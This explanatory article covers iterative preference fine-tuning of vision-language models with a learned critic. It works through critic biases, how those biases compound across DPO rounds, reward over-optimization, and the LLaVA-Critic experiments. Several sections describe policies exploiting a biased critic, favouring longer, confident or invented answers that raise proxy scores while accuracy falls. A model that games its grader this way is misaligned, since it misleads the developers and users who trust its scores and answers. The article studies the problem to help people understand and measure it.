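# Iterative preference fine-tuning with a learned critic: when a model judges its own improvements

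## How a critic-guided training loop works

Iterative preference fine-tuning trains a language model on rankings of its own answers. The model writes several answers to one prompt, another model ranks them, and a training step makes the top answer more probable relative to the bottom one. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people supplied the rankings. Human rankings are slow and expensive to collect. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes most of the popular datasets for this style of training as synthetic, meaning that a strong model picks the winner and the loser.

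Training moves a model toward the answers that the ranking model scores highly, whether or not they are correct.

The policy is the model being trained, which writes the answers. The critic is any model that scores or ranks those answers; many papers call it a "judge" or "reward model" instead. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked better and one marked worse. A round is one full cycle of writing answers, judging them and fine-tuning. Most of this research concerns vision-language models, which take an image or a video with a text prompt and reply in text.

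### One image question, one round

*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains an open critic for image tasks and describes a loop that makes a good template. One of its examples pairs a picture of a small train in a park with the question "What are the specifics visible in the image?" and two answers, one with the right number of train cars and one with the wrong number. Suppose the policy writes three more answers.

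| Answer | Checked against the picture | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| A. A small train with four red cars stands on a track in a park, near potted plants, a building and a wooden fence. | Correct and full | +4 |
| B. A small train with four red cars travels along a track in a park, with potted plants nearby. | The train is standing still | +2 |
| C. A small train in a park. | Correct, but thin | 0 |
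| D. A small train with six cars travels along a track in a park, with potted plants nearby. | Wrong number of cars, and the train is standing still | −2 |
| E. A six-car train carries a group of laughing children past potted plants while a driver in a blue cap waves from the front and a dog runs alongside. | Wrong number of cars; children, driver and dog invented | −4 |

The five answers differ because the policy samples at random from its own probability distribution. The critic then compares every answer with every other answer in both orders, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 comparisons. Each comparison yields a relative score $a_{ij}$ for answer $j$ when it appears after answer $i$. The net score of an answer is the sum of the scores it received minus the sum of the scores the others received against it:

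$$r_i = \sum_{k \neq i} a_{ki} - \sum_{l \neq i} a_{il}$$

The scores in the table come from the simplest possible critic, which gives 1 when the later answer wins and 0 when it loses. Answer A wins all four of its comparisons, so it scores 4 − 0 = 4, while answer E loses all four and scores 0 − 4 = −4.

Running both orders corrects for position bias. If the critic adds a constant bonus to whichever answer comes later, that bonus enters each sum four times, and the subtraction removes it. The subtraction doesn't remove a bonus for long answers, because a long answer receives it in either position.

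The loop pairs the highest-scored answer, A, as the preferred response with the lowest-scored answer, E, as the rejected one, and discards B, C and D. Xiong and colleagues build such pairs from thousands of image questions, fine-tune the policy on them, and repeat the process from the updated policy for a total of three rounds.

A critic that favors length and vivid detail might well rank E first and C last among the same five answers. The resulting preference pair has the same form as the good one, so the training step cannot distinguish them.

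### The training step

The training step is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler route to the goal of RLHF. That goal is to maximise the average reward of the policy's answers, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Mathematicians already knew the form of the best solution:

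$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, take the reference model and multiply the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward $r$. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around and wrote the reward in terms of the policy. They then put it into the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The awkward normalising constant cancels in that difference, and what remains is a loss that needs only preference pairs:

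$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The prompt $x$ is the picture plus the question, $y_w$ is the better answer, and $y_l$ is the worse one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights θ, produces answer $y$ to that prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the reference model, which is normally a copy of the policy from before training. The shift $s(y)$ is positive if answer $y$ is more probable under the policy than under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs. The number β controls how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference model, with a small β allowing large departures.

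Before the first update, the policy and the reference are identical, so both shifts are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of answer A and halves that of answer E. The term inside σ rises to 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. Each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to σ of the same term with its sign reversed. This factor starts at 0.5, has now dropped to 0.465 and approaches zero as the gap between the two shifts widens.

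Two features of this loss affect how a flawed critic can influence training. The loss includes which answer the critic ranked higher but not its confidence, so a near-tie and a clear win start with the same weight. The loss also rewards only the gap between the two answers' probabilities. Lambert points out that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the worse answer's falling further, and some of the freed probability may go to answers the critic never compared.

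### What happens to the reference model between rounds

The reference model stays fixed within each round. Developers choose whether to update it between rounds, and that choice changes what the loop optimises.

According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the usual practice is to use the policy from the end of each round as the reference model for the next. The penalty then measures distance from the previous round's model rather than the original. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) presents this as an advantage because the penalty returns to zero at the start of each stage and a distant starting point no longer constrains the policy. *TPMM-DPO* warns that any damage from noisy preferences in one round also carries over into the reference for the next.

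In the idealised case where each round reaches its optimum under the same reward, each reset of the reference model multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. Three rounds therefore give a factor of exp(3r/β), the same as a single round with β cut to a third. If the original model stays as the reference, the factor remains exp(r/β) however many rounds are run. Real training stops short of its optimum and uses a limited number of pairs, so these formulas indicate the direction of the effect but don't predict its exact size.

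*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) compares a version that continues from the previous round's model with one that resets both the policy and the reference to the initial model every cycle. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a parameter between 0 and 1 to set how closely the reference tracks the current policy. The label "iterative DPO" covers all of these, so it is worth checking which one an experiment used before comparing its results with another's.

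### Who the critic is

A frozen critic keeps the same weights in every round, as in LLaVA-Critic. Its flaws are fixed, but the answers it evaluates keep changing, and the policy can drift toward answers unlike any in the critic's training data. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty, which keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate.

In self-judging, the same weights serve as both policy and critic. The model writes five answers, then grades them under a different prompt. Any update that changes how it writes also changes how it grades. Its grading could get better or worse, and the loop has no fixed external standard to show which has happened.

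A critic retrained between rounds is a separate model that is trained again as the policy changes, for example on new human labels for the policy's latest answers. This addresses the drift problem if the new labels come from a better source than the old critic. If the old critic supplies them, its errors carry over to the new one.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as improvement without continuing human supervision, and explicitly allows outside critics and teacher models. A method described as "self-improvement" therefore may or may not use the model as its own critic.

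### How critics go wrong

A critic bias is a systematic error in the critic's preferences. Four kinds come up again and again.

Length bias is a preference for the longer of two answers with the same content. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) found that length bias was stronger than sensitivity to order in image critics. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias in text critics varies by model family, so a correction tuned on one provider's model may fail on another's.

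Order bias, or position bias, means the critic's verdict depends on which answer it reads first. It is the easiest of the four to remove, for the reason given above.

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. It is hard to measure because a model may actually write better captions than its rivals. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, separated quality from favouritism using 1.29 million caption scores from 12 models. They found self-preference in representative models and mutual preference within some model families. In a self-judging loop, the same model writes all five answers, so the bias cannot favour one model over another, but it could still favour the answer most typical of the model's own style.

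The last kind is a preference for plausible wording over truth, which is probably the most worrying kind for image models. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a park bench and a question about the park's name. One answer correctly says that the name is not visible, while the other invents a name and claims it is inscribed on the bench. The critic picks the invented name, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, replies that the picture does not show one. Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias, and length bias does not fully explain it. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 points lower when the more informative answer was the wrong one, and the gap was still 44.6 points when the answers were equal in length.

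The bench example also shows that improving the critic's image perception would not be enough. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes perception errors, where the critic misreads the image, from cases where it reads the image correctly when asked directly but still follows the plausible answer.

Systematic errors in the critic affect training differently from random ones. If a critic picks the wrong answer at random in one pair out of five, training slows down, but the errors largely cancel over thousands of pairs. Errors at the same rate caused by a preference for long answers consistently push the policy toward longer answers, and more data strengthens that effect. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, a model trained by DPO on labels that favoured hedging phrases such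 as "appears to be" went on to hedge 2.3 times as often.

Asking the same critic again is a poor test for bias. Lee and colleagues measured a variance of 0.0 across three runs of LLaVA-Critic, yet its scores were often wrong. When they swapped the image for an unrelated one, the larger version lowered its scores by only a quarter of the possible amount on average. Repeatable scores do not prove bias either, since a critic can repeat a mistake about one picture without making similar mistakes elsewhere. Detecting bias requires checking whether errors across many prompts correlate with some feature of the answers, such as length.

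Signal detection theory adds a distinction between a critic that has become worse at telling right from wrong and one that has lowered its bar for accepting answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 image critics the same answers with and without a plausible explanation attached. Without explanations, the critics accepted 57.6% of wrong answers on average (the false-positive rate). With a plain justification, they accepted 70.3%. They also accepted more of the correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. On average, the explanations lowered the critics' bar without clearly changing their ability to tell right from wrong.

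If the critic became equally lenient toward every answer, it would do little harm in a loop that only ranks answers against each other. But when only some of the five answers come with a persuasive explanation, the explanation can determine which answer in a pair ranks higher.

### What counts as an improvement

Researchers usually report that these loops reduce hallucination and improve understanding. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as text that is inaccurate or inconsistent with the image. Researchers first looked only at invented objects, then added wrong attributes, wrong relations between objects, and errors of any type. For video or plain text, hallucination is anything the footage or the facts do not support.

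"Understanding" here means the share of questions a model answers correctly on a set of tests. *Focus Matters* (2026) lists typical categories of perception, such as counting, colour, position and reading text, and of cognition, which covers commonsense reasoning, calculation, translation and code. The boundary between understanding and hallucination is loose. *MaskCD* (2025), for example, takes the existence, count, colour and position questions from MME, a widely used test of image models, and reports the results as a hallucination score.

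The more important difference between benchmarks is how they are graded. On a critic-scored benchmark, such as MMHal-Bench, a model grades the answers. MMHal-Bench is a set of open-ended questions about images, designed to provoke hallucination. On a rule-scored benchmark, such as POPE, a fixed rule grades them. POPE's questions take the form "Is there a ... in the image?", and each yes or no is checked against a list. People use critic-scored tests because they can handle free-form answers, but these tests can share the training critic's weaknesses. A policy that has learned to write long, confident, detailed answers may score well with the grader for the same reason that it scored well with the critic. Using a different model as grader helps less than it seems to if both models favor the same kinds of answers.

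*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, the best-known rule-scored measure for captions. CHAIR compares the objects named in a caption with those that human annotators marked or described in the image. It uses 80 object types and a list of synonyms, so "woman" or "player" counts as a person. CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are invented.

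In the paper's own example, one model captioned a picture of a woman on the phone "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," but the picture has no bench. One of the three objects named is invented, so CHAIRi is 1/3, or 0.33. CHAIRs is 1.00 because the only caption contains an invented object. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored zero on both. For the two captions together, CHAIRs is 1/2 (one of two captions) and CHAIRi is 1/5 (one of five objects).

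CHAIR's great merit here is that it does not reward fluent prose, but it is crude. It matches strings without regard to context, and Chen and colleagues had to exclude "orange" because the word so often meant the colour. It checks whether an object type is present but not how many there are, so it would not penalise the mistake of six train cars for four. It could also match the train's "cars" to automobiles and penalise the correct caption.

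CHAIR also favors short captions. If an image shows a woman, the caption "A woman" gets a perfect score. Invented objects tend to appear late in a caption, as Chen and colleagues confirm, so a model can improve its CHAIR score by stopping earlier. Careful evaluations therefore also measure completeness. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) reports the share of real objects that the captions mention, along with average caption length, and *SAGE* (2026) pairs CHAIRi with a coverage score. A fall in CHAIR is decent evidence that a model invents less if coverage and length stay the same, but if captions get shorter, that alone might explain the fall.

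One question to ask about any experiment with such a loop is whether the error grows from round to round. A biased critic does harm in the first round by mislabelling pairs. Amplification means that the error grows beyond that initial harm, so a single before-and-after comparison cannot reveal it. Another question is whether anyone measured the reported gain independently of the critic, with a rule, human judges, or at least a grader that does not share the critic's biases.

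## What repetition does to a critic's bias, in theory

When the reference model resets after every round, each round contributes another factor of exp(r/β) at its optimum, where r is the critic's reward. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* works this out for an image model whose reward can differ from one stage to the next. After M rounds,

$$\pi_M(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_m(x,y)\right)$$

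If the critic is frozen, every $r_m$ is the same function r, so the factor becomes exp(M·r/β). If the reference is also fixed at the original model, the factor stays at exp(r/β), because each round solves the same problem.

The sum scales every part of the reward equally, so if a critic's score reflects both accuracy and a bias toward length, both grow in proportion to M.

### A small bonus over three rounds

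Suppose a policy starts out writing two captions of one picture equally often. The captions are equally accurate, but one is longer. The critic gives the longer caption a bonus of 0.1, and β is also 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer caption then wins 52.5% of comparisons. An auditor would need about 1,600 comparisons for that win rate to be two standard errors above 50%.

If the reference resets each round, every round adds 0.1/0.1 = 1 to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the longer caption's probability divided by the shorter one's. The longer caption's share of their combined probability then rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds. If the reference stays fixed, the share stops at 73%.

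Suppose the shorter caption is more accurate and the critic gives it 0.05 for that. The net reward still favours the longer caption by 0.05, and the worse caption's share rises to 62%, 73% and 82% over successive rounds. If the critic gives 0.15 for accuracy, the better caption reaches those shares instead. Extra rounds under a biased critic can therefore improve accuracy on some prompts and reduce it on others, depending on whether the critic's reward for length or for accuracy is larger for each pair. Average accuracy over the whole test set can rise while the bias grows.

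### A bonus that grows with the policy

A frozen critic adds the same bonus every round. When a model judges itself, the update that makes long captions more likely may also make the model grade them more generously. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 plus 0.02 times the log-odds the policy has already reached. This model is illustrative, not a published finding, and the 0.02 is arbitrary. The bonus is then 0.1 in the first round, 0.12 in the second and 0.144 in the third.

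| After round | Original reference kept | Reference reset, fixed bonus | Reference reset, growing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) |
| 2 | 1 (73%) | 2 (88%) | 2.2 (90%) |
| 3 | 1 (73%) | 3 (95%) | 3.64 (97%) |

*Log-odds of the longer caption, with its share in brackets.*

Both loops that reset the reference amplify the bias, since it keeps growing after the first round. Only the loop with the growing bonus involves feedback from policy to critic. Percentages above 95% have little room to rise and hardly show this difference, so an experiment that reports only percentages in that range could easily miss the feedback. The difference is clearer in the log-odds, which rise by 1 each round with the fixed bonus and by 1, 1.2 and 1.44 over three rounds with the growing one. After ten rounds, the total increases would be 10 and about 26.

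The growth term is closely related to the reward analysed theoretically in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is the log-probability that the current model assigns to an answer. The difference in this reward between two answers is their log-odds, so the illustration above is equivalent to a constant bonus plus a small amount of self-reward. With the self-reward alone, each round's optimum raises the policy's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them. At β = 1, this squares the odds between two answers every round, so the favourite's probability rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and then 96%.

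Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds, assuming that the model class contains the best policy and that the most likely answer always leads by a clear margin. In this proof, a "poor" model is one that spreads its probability so thinly that even its most likely answer is improbable. Repeated rounds concentrate the probability, but in the exact version of the update the most likely answer never changes. A model that slightly favours an invented park name at the start therefore ends up nearly certain of it. The theorem explains well why such loops settle down, but it doesn't address whether the answer is true. Practical self-judging uses a separate grading prompt, which may bring in knowledge that the raw log-probability doesn't reflect.

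### Why random mistakes behave differently

Suppose a critic has no bias but reverses one verdict in five at random. For two equally good captions, the win rate stays at 50%, so training doesn't push the policy toward either one. If the critic also gives the longer caption the 0.1 length bonus, the reversals lower that caption's win rate from 52.5% to 51.5%, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.06. Symmetric noise introduces no new bias, but it shrinks every small preference by the same factor, here 0.6, including the preference for accuracy.

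Finite samples leave some chance error. If these errors are independent from round to round, their typical total after M rounds grows with the square root of M, while a bias grows in proportion to M. The errors may not be independent, because a frozen critic that misjudges one picture will probably misjudge it again in the next round. The error then accumulates for that picture, even when the critic's errors across pictures have no consistent direction. Fresh prompts in each round would mostly avoid this.

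Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, provide some evidence on how DPO responds to balanced and unbalanced labels. They trained language models on survey questions where two demographic groups disagree, varying one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. When the labels leaned one way, models whose last stage was DPO leaned further than the labels did on questions the training data covered. When the labels were evenly split, a final DPO stage left the model close to its previous preference. The labels came from surveys and each run had a single DPO stage, so the study tests parts of the theory but not repeated training on a learned critic's judgments.

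The second result is what the formula predicts. Balanced labels imply no difference in reward, so the formula multiplies the reference by exp(0) = 1 and leaves it unchanged. In a loop with resets, replacing the biased critic with a perfect one after round three would therefore stop the longer caption's share from growing but leave it at 95%. Liu and colleagues found that DPO needed a clear majority of opposing labels to bring an extreme preference back to neutral, while a second stage of supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, needed only a roughly even mix. If the original model had stayed as the reference, a perfect critic would in theory return the captions to 50%.

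### Why developers reset the reference anyway

Holding the reference fixed as a safeguard involves a trade-off. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a strong penalty toward the original model keeps the policy from improving much, while a weak penalty allows both large improvements and what they call coverage collapse. In their worst case, the original model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best answer. Plain policy-gradient training then drives the probability of that answer close to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

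Repeated resets combined with a strong penalty avoid the problem. Each round takes a small, easy step, and together the steps reach the highest attainable reward. Huang and colleagues prove this for a simplified class of models with frozen features, and for reinforcement-learning methods related to DPO, not for DPO itself. The result is optimal only under the reward function used in training, so if that function comes from a biased critic, the proof guarantees that training reaches the answer the critic scores highest.

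*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) derives the same accumulation for another training method. It also shows that an answer with zero probability at the start stays at zero. But useful answers and bad habits that are rare at first both become common enough to sample.

There is also a middle course. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) penalises distance from both the original model and the latest one. In the caption example, with a weight a on the original model and 1 − a on the latest, the log-odds follow

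$$L_{m+1} = (1-a)\,L_m + 1$$

With a = 0.5, the log-odds rise from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and level off at 2, a share of 88%. Under the illustrative growing bonus, the rule becomes (1.2 − a)·L + 1, which levels off only if a is above 0.2. An anchor to the original model can therefore keep the bias from growing without limit if the anchor is stronger than the feedback.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* provides the nearest experimental check. It seeded small language models with traits such as superstitious optimism, then ran cycles of DPO in which the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When each cycle continued from the last, with the reference reset to match, the trait often grew until it saturated. Amplification mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model. It persisted only with a constant learning rate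 and a large dataset, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. This matches the derivation's prediction, but restarting changed both the policy's starting weights and its reference, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The loop also had no critic, since it always preferred the latest model's output.

### What theorists have proved about related loops

Compounding can occur without DPO or rejected answers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model produces K images, a user picks one with a probability that rises with its reward r, and the next model is trained to imitate the picks. When K is very large, each generation multiplies the old distribution by exp(r), so t generations equal one round of RLHF with β = 1/t. With a finite K, no output's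 probability can grow more than K-fold in one generation. In the long run only the highest-reward outputs remain. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that the reward has an upper limit the starting model can reach.

The image experiment by Ferbach and colleagues shows how a bias can enter without anybody asking for it. The reward was an image classifier's confidence in whichever of ten classes it chose. No class was named in the reward, yet the mix of classes became more and more uneven over the generations, which they attribute to the classifier's confidence varying by class. When real images made up two-thirds of each training set, the mix stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off. They also prove a bound on total drift when the curated share is below 1/K, whether the rest of the training set is real data or samples from the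 initial model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data was no defence when an adversary did the selecting, so worse curation requires more real data.

Another line of theory locates the bias in the policy. Iterated learning is a model from cognitive science in which each learner in a chain learns from the previous learner's output, as children learn a language from adults. Ren, Guo and colleagues applied it to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They assume that every learner starts from the same prior beliefs, updates them by Bayes' rule and passes on examples of the single hypothesis it finds most probable. The chain then converges on a peak of the shared prior, among the hypotheses that a filter allows through. The critic in a training loop corresponds to this filter. On this account,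 the policy's own biases can grow even with an unbiased critic, wherever the critic's scores don't depend on them.

Ren and colleagues tested the filter on a puzzle in which models had to infer which objects switch on a light. Without checking, the final rules of one GPT-3.5 version fitted 5.6 of 8 given examples on average. The average was 6.6 when the model checked its own rules and 7.4 with an exact outside checker. They also ran several rounds of DPO on Llama 2 with another language model as critic, and answers grew steadily longer. Telling the critic to prefer concise answers slowed the growth and kept helpfulness high, but pushing too hard for brevity reduced helpfulness sharply.

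The assumption that every generation starts fresh fits iterative DPO poorly, since its weights usually carry over. It does fit the supervised loops in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, where seeded traits mostly persisted or faded. That result may not contradict Ren and colleagues, because their theory predicts a drift toward the model's own prior, and a trait the experimenters just added is not part of that prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) tests the theory by fine-tuning on natural text, and argues that passing on a large sample (50,000 passages) slows the growth of bias without eliminating it.

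All of these results concern one model and a fixed source of selection. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on each other's outputs. Their framework includes a generator paired with a classifier, which is the closest this theory comes to a critic retrained between rounds. The pair settles at a stable point if each model receives enough real data in every round. This result assumes smooth, strongly convex losses, which real networks don't have. With two models, more human curation no longer guarantees better alignment. In a simulated pair, increasing the curation of one model raised the other's alignment when the coupling was weak and lowered it when the coupling was strong. The single-model theorems therefore don't carry over to a retrained critic, which needs its own analysis.

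### Where the formula stops applying

The compounding formula rests on three idealisations. First, the critic's preferences must fit a single reward, which rules out a critic that ranks A over B, B over C and C over A. Second, each round must reach its optimum. Third, the sampled answers must be varied enough to show the critic's preferences across everything the policy might write. The formula also describes only the end of each round, not the gradients along the way, which help explain why self-judging loops can collapse.

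A perfectly consistent critic also breaks the first condition, though less obviously. If it always picks the longer of two equally good captions, no finite reward gap fits its verdicts. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the policy favors longer captions more strongly, and the shift stops only when training ends. The bonus of 0.1 may therefore understate how much a consistently biased critic shifts the policy in one round.

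The cost of incomplete coverage is clearest in work on over-optimization, meaning training that continues to improve the proxy score after real quality has stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for RLHF. They let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of human raters, trained a proxy on its labels, and followed the gold score while they optimised against the proxy. With reinforcement learning, the gold score follows a curve of the form

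$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve rises, peaks and falls.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO shows the same rise and fall in quality, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to judge win rates. With a weak penalty, performance typically peaked within the first quarter of the data, then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. The smallest model deteriorated soonest and relied most on length as a shortcut. Correcting for length changed the curves, but win rates still rose and then fell. GPT-4 is itself a critic, so these win rates would not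 reveal a bias it shares with the training labels.

Rafailov and colleagues also give a three-answer example showing that random errors can matter even when they cancel out. Suppose one label says the first answer beats the second, another says the reverse, and no label mentions the third. The contradictory labels cancel, but the loss is equally low whether the policy splits its probability between the first two answers or moves all of it to the third. The policy can therefore drift toward answers the critic has never seen, even though the noise doesn't favor any of the answers the critic has compared.

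Those experiments used a fixed dataset and a single round. *TPMM-DPO* extends the argument to several rounds, where over-optimization depends on the stability of the reference as well as on β. KL divergence is the usual warning sign, but it resets whenever the reference does. A policy can therefore pass the peak of the curve in three short steps, none of which looks large. Measuring the distance from the original model as well would reveal the total change.

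## LLaVA-Critic: three rounds under a critic that does not change

Xiong and colleagues built LLaVA-Critic by fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model, to grade answers about images. They then froze the critic and used it to guide three rounds of DPO on the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision. Because the critic doesn't change, any growth in its influence over the rounds comes from repetition alone.

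### How the critic learned to judge

The training set contains 113,000 judging examples on 46,000 images. Some show one answer with a score, and others show two answers with a judgment of which is better. GPT-4o supplied the scores and the written reasons, while people supplied some of the pairwise preferences. The critic trained for a single pass through the data, learning to produce both the judgment and the reason. Xiong and colleagues also trained an earlier version on 53,000 examples from fewer sources.

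Before this training, LLaVA-OneVision was a poor grader. The 7B model often gave the same verdict regardless of the input, such as "Tie" on one benchmark and a score of 6 on another. After training, its scores were distributed much like GPT-4o's.

| Critic | Correlation with GPT-4o, familiar prompts | Agreement with people on pairs, familiar prompts | Correlation with human scores, unfamiliar prompts | Agreement with people on pairs, unfamiliar prompts |
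|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.364 | 64.0% | 0.151 | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B, smaller training set | 0.712 | 69.2% | 0.312 | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 0.732 | 72.2% | 0.314 | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 0.634 | 70.8% | 0.287 | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic 72B | 0.754 | 73.6% | 0.393 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | – | 73.4% | 0.439 | 73.6% |

*Pairs exclude ties.*

"Familiar" means the critic's training data included the same kind of grading instructions. The first column covers 14,174 answers that 13 models gave on seven benchmarks. The unfamiliar prompts come from MLLM-as-a-Judge, a collection of human judgments of answers about images.

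The 7B critic's correlation drops from 0.73 in the first column to 0.31 in the third, where the prompts are new and the comparison is with human scores instead of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o reaches only 0.44 against the same human scores, so a good part of the drop probably reflects disagreement between GPT-4o and people. Still, a correlation of 0.31 means the critic's scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in the human scores.

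The loop depends on comparisons, where the critic does better. Its choice matches the human preference on 69% of unfamiliar pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But those pairs came from several models of very different strength. In the loop, all five answers come from one policy, so they are probably harder to tell apart.

An agreement rate also can't show whether the remaining errors are random or systematic. The swapped-image test by Lee, Park and Im gives some reason to suspect that some are systematic, since LLaVA-Critic's scores fell much less than they should have when the image didn't match the text.

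### The loop in practice

According to a copy of the released 7B policy's description in the PaddleNLP model library, the training prompts are 9,400 image questions. They come from LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier project on learning from human preferences. Each round applies the loop from the train example to every question, which takes 188,000 comparisons per round, and ends with a single pass of DPO over the resulting pairs.

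The published formula for the net score subtracts one sum from the other, and the method would fail if it added them instead. With a consistent win-or-lose critic like the one in that example, an answer that beats three others gets 3 points from the first sum and 1 from the second. Adding the sums would give every answer a total of 4, so the loop couldn't pick a best or worst answer.

The policy presumably sees each of the 9,400 questions three times, once per round, so the critic's mistakes about particular pictures can accumulate. The critic's training data also included 9,400 pairs from LLaVA-RLHF, so the critic was probably grading answers to questions it had been trained on. That may have made it more accurate during these rounds than its results on unfamiliar prompts suggest.

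It is less clear what happened to the reference model. Xiong and colleagues write that the updated model becomes the new starting checkpoint, which suggests the reference resets too. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), whose *EACO* is a similar project, point out that the LLaVA-Critic paper doesn't elaborate on its DPO training. That leaves open whether the three rounds compounded the critic's reward.

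### What the policies gained

Xiong and colleagues tested the final policies on six open-ended benchmarks. LLaVA-in-the-Wild, LLaVA-Wilder, WildVision-Bench and LiveBench cover conversation about images, Video Detailed Captioning covers descriptions of video, and MMHal-Bench covers hallucination. GPT models grade the responses on all six.

LLaVA-Critic also runs the same loop with two other critics: LLaVA-OneVision, with no training as a judge, and LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, which learned from human preferences.

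| Policy and critic | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | LLaVA-Wilder | WildVision | LiveBench | Video captions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B, before the loop** | 90.7 | 67.8 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.75 | 3.19 |
| Untrained LLaVA-OneVision | 98.6 | 70.9 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.77 | 3.79 |
| Human-preference reward model | 97.5 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| LLaVA-Critic, smaller training set | 98.1 | 70.5 | 67.2 | 85.1 | 3.83 | 3.85 |
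| LLaVA-Critic | 100.3 | 71.6 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| **72B, before the loop** | 93.5 | 72.0 | 51.7 | 81.5 | 3.60 | 3.61 |
| Human-preference reward model | 103.2 | 75.2 | 65.2 | 86.2 | 3.85 | 3.67 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 104.4 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 3.86 | 3.77 |

Every loop raised the scores on all six tests. LLaVA-Critic beat the human-preference reward model on five of them at 7B and on all six at 72B, usually by a small margin.

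The untrained critic did surprisingly well. It raised the policy's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild from 90.7 to 98.6, 82% of the gain that LLaVA-Critic produced. The share was also 82% on LLaVA-Wilder, 95% on WildVision-Bench, 93% on LiveBench and 83% on MMHal-Bench. Training the critic accounted for most of the improvement only on video captions. Xiong and colleagues call this baseline a zero-shot reward model, which suggests a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy probably isn't judging itself in the strict sense.

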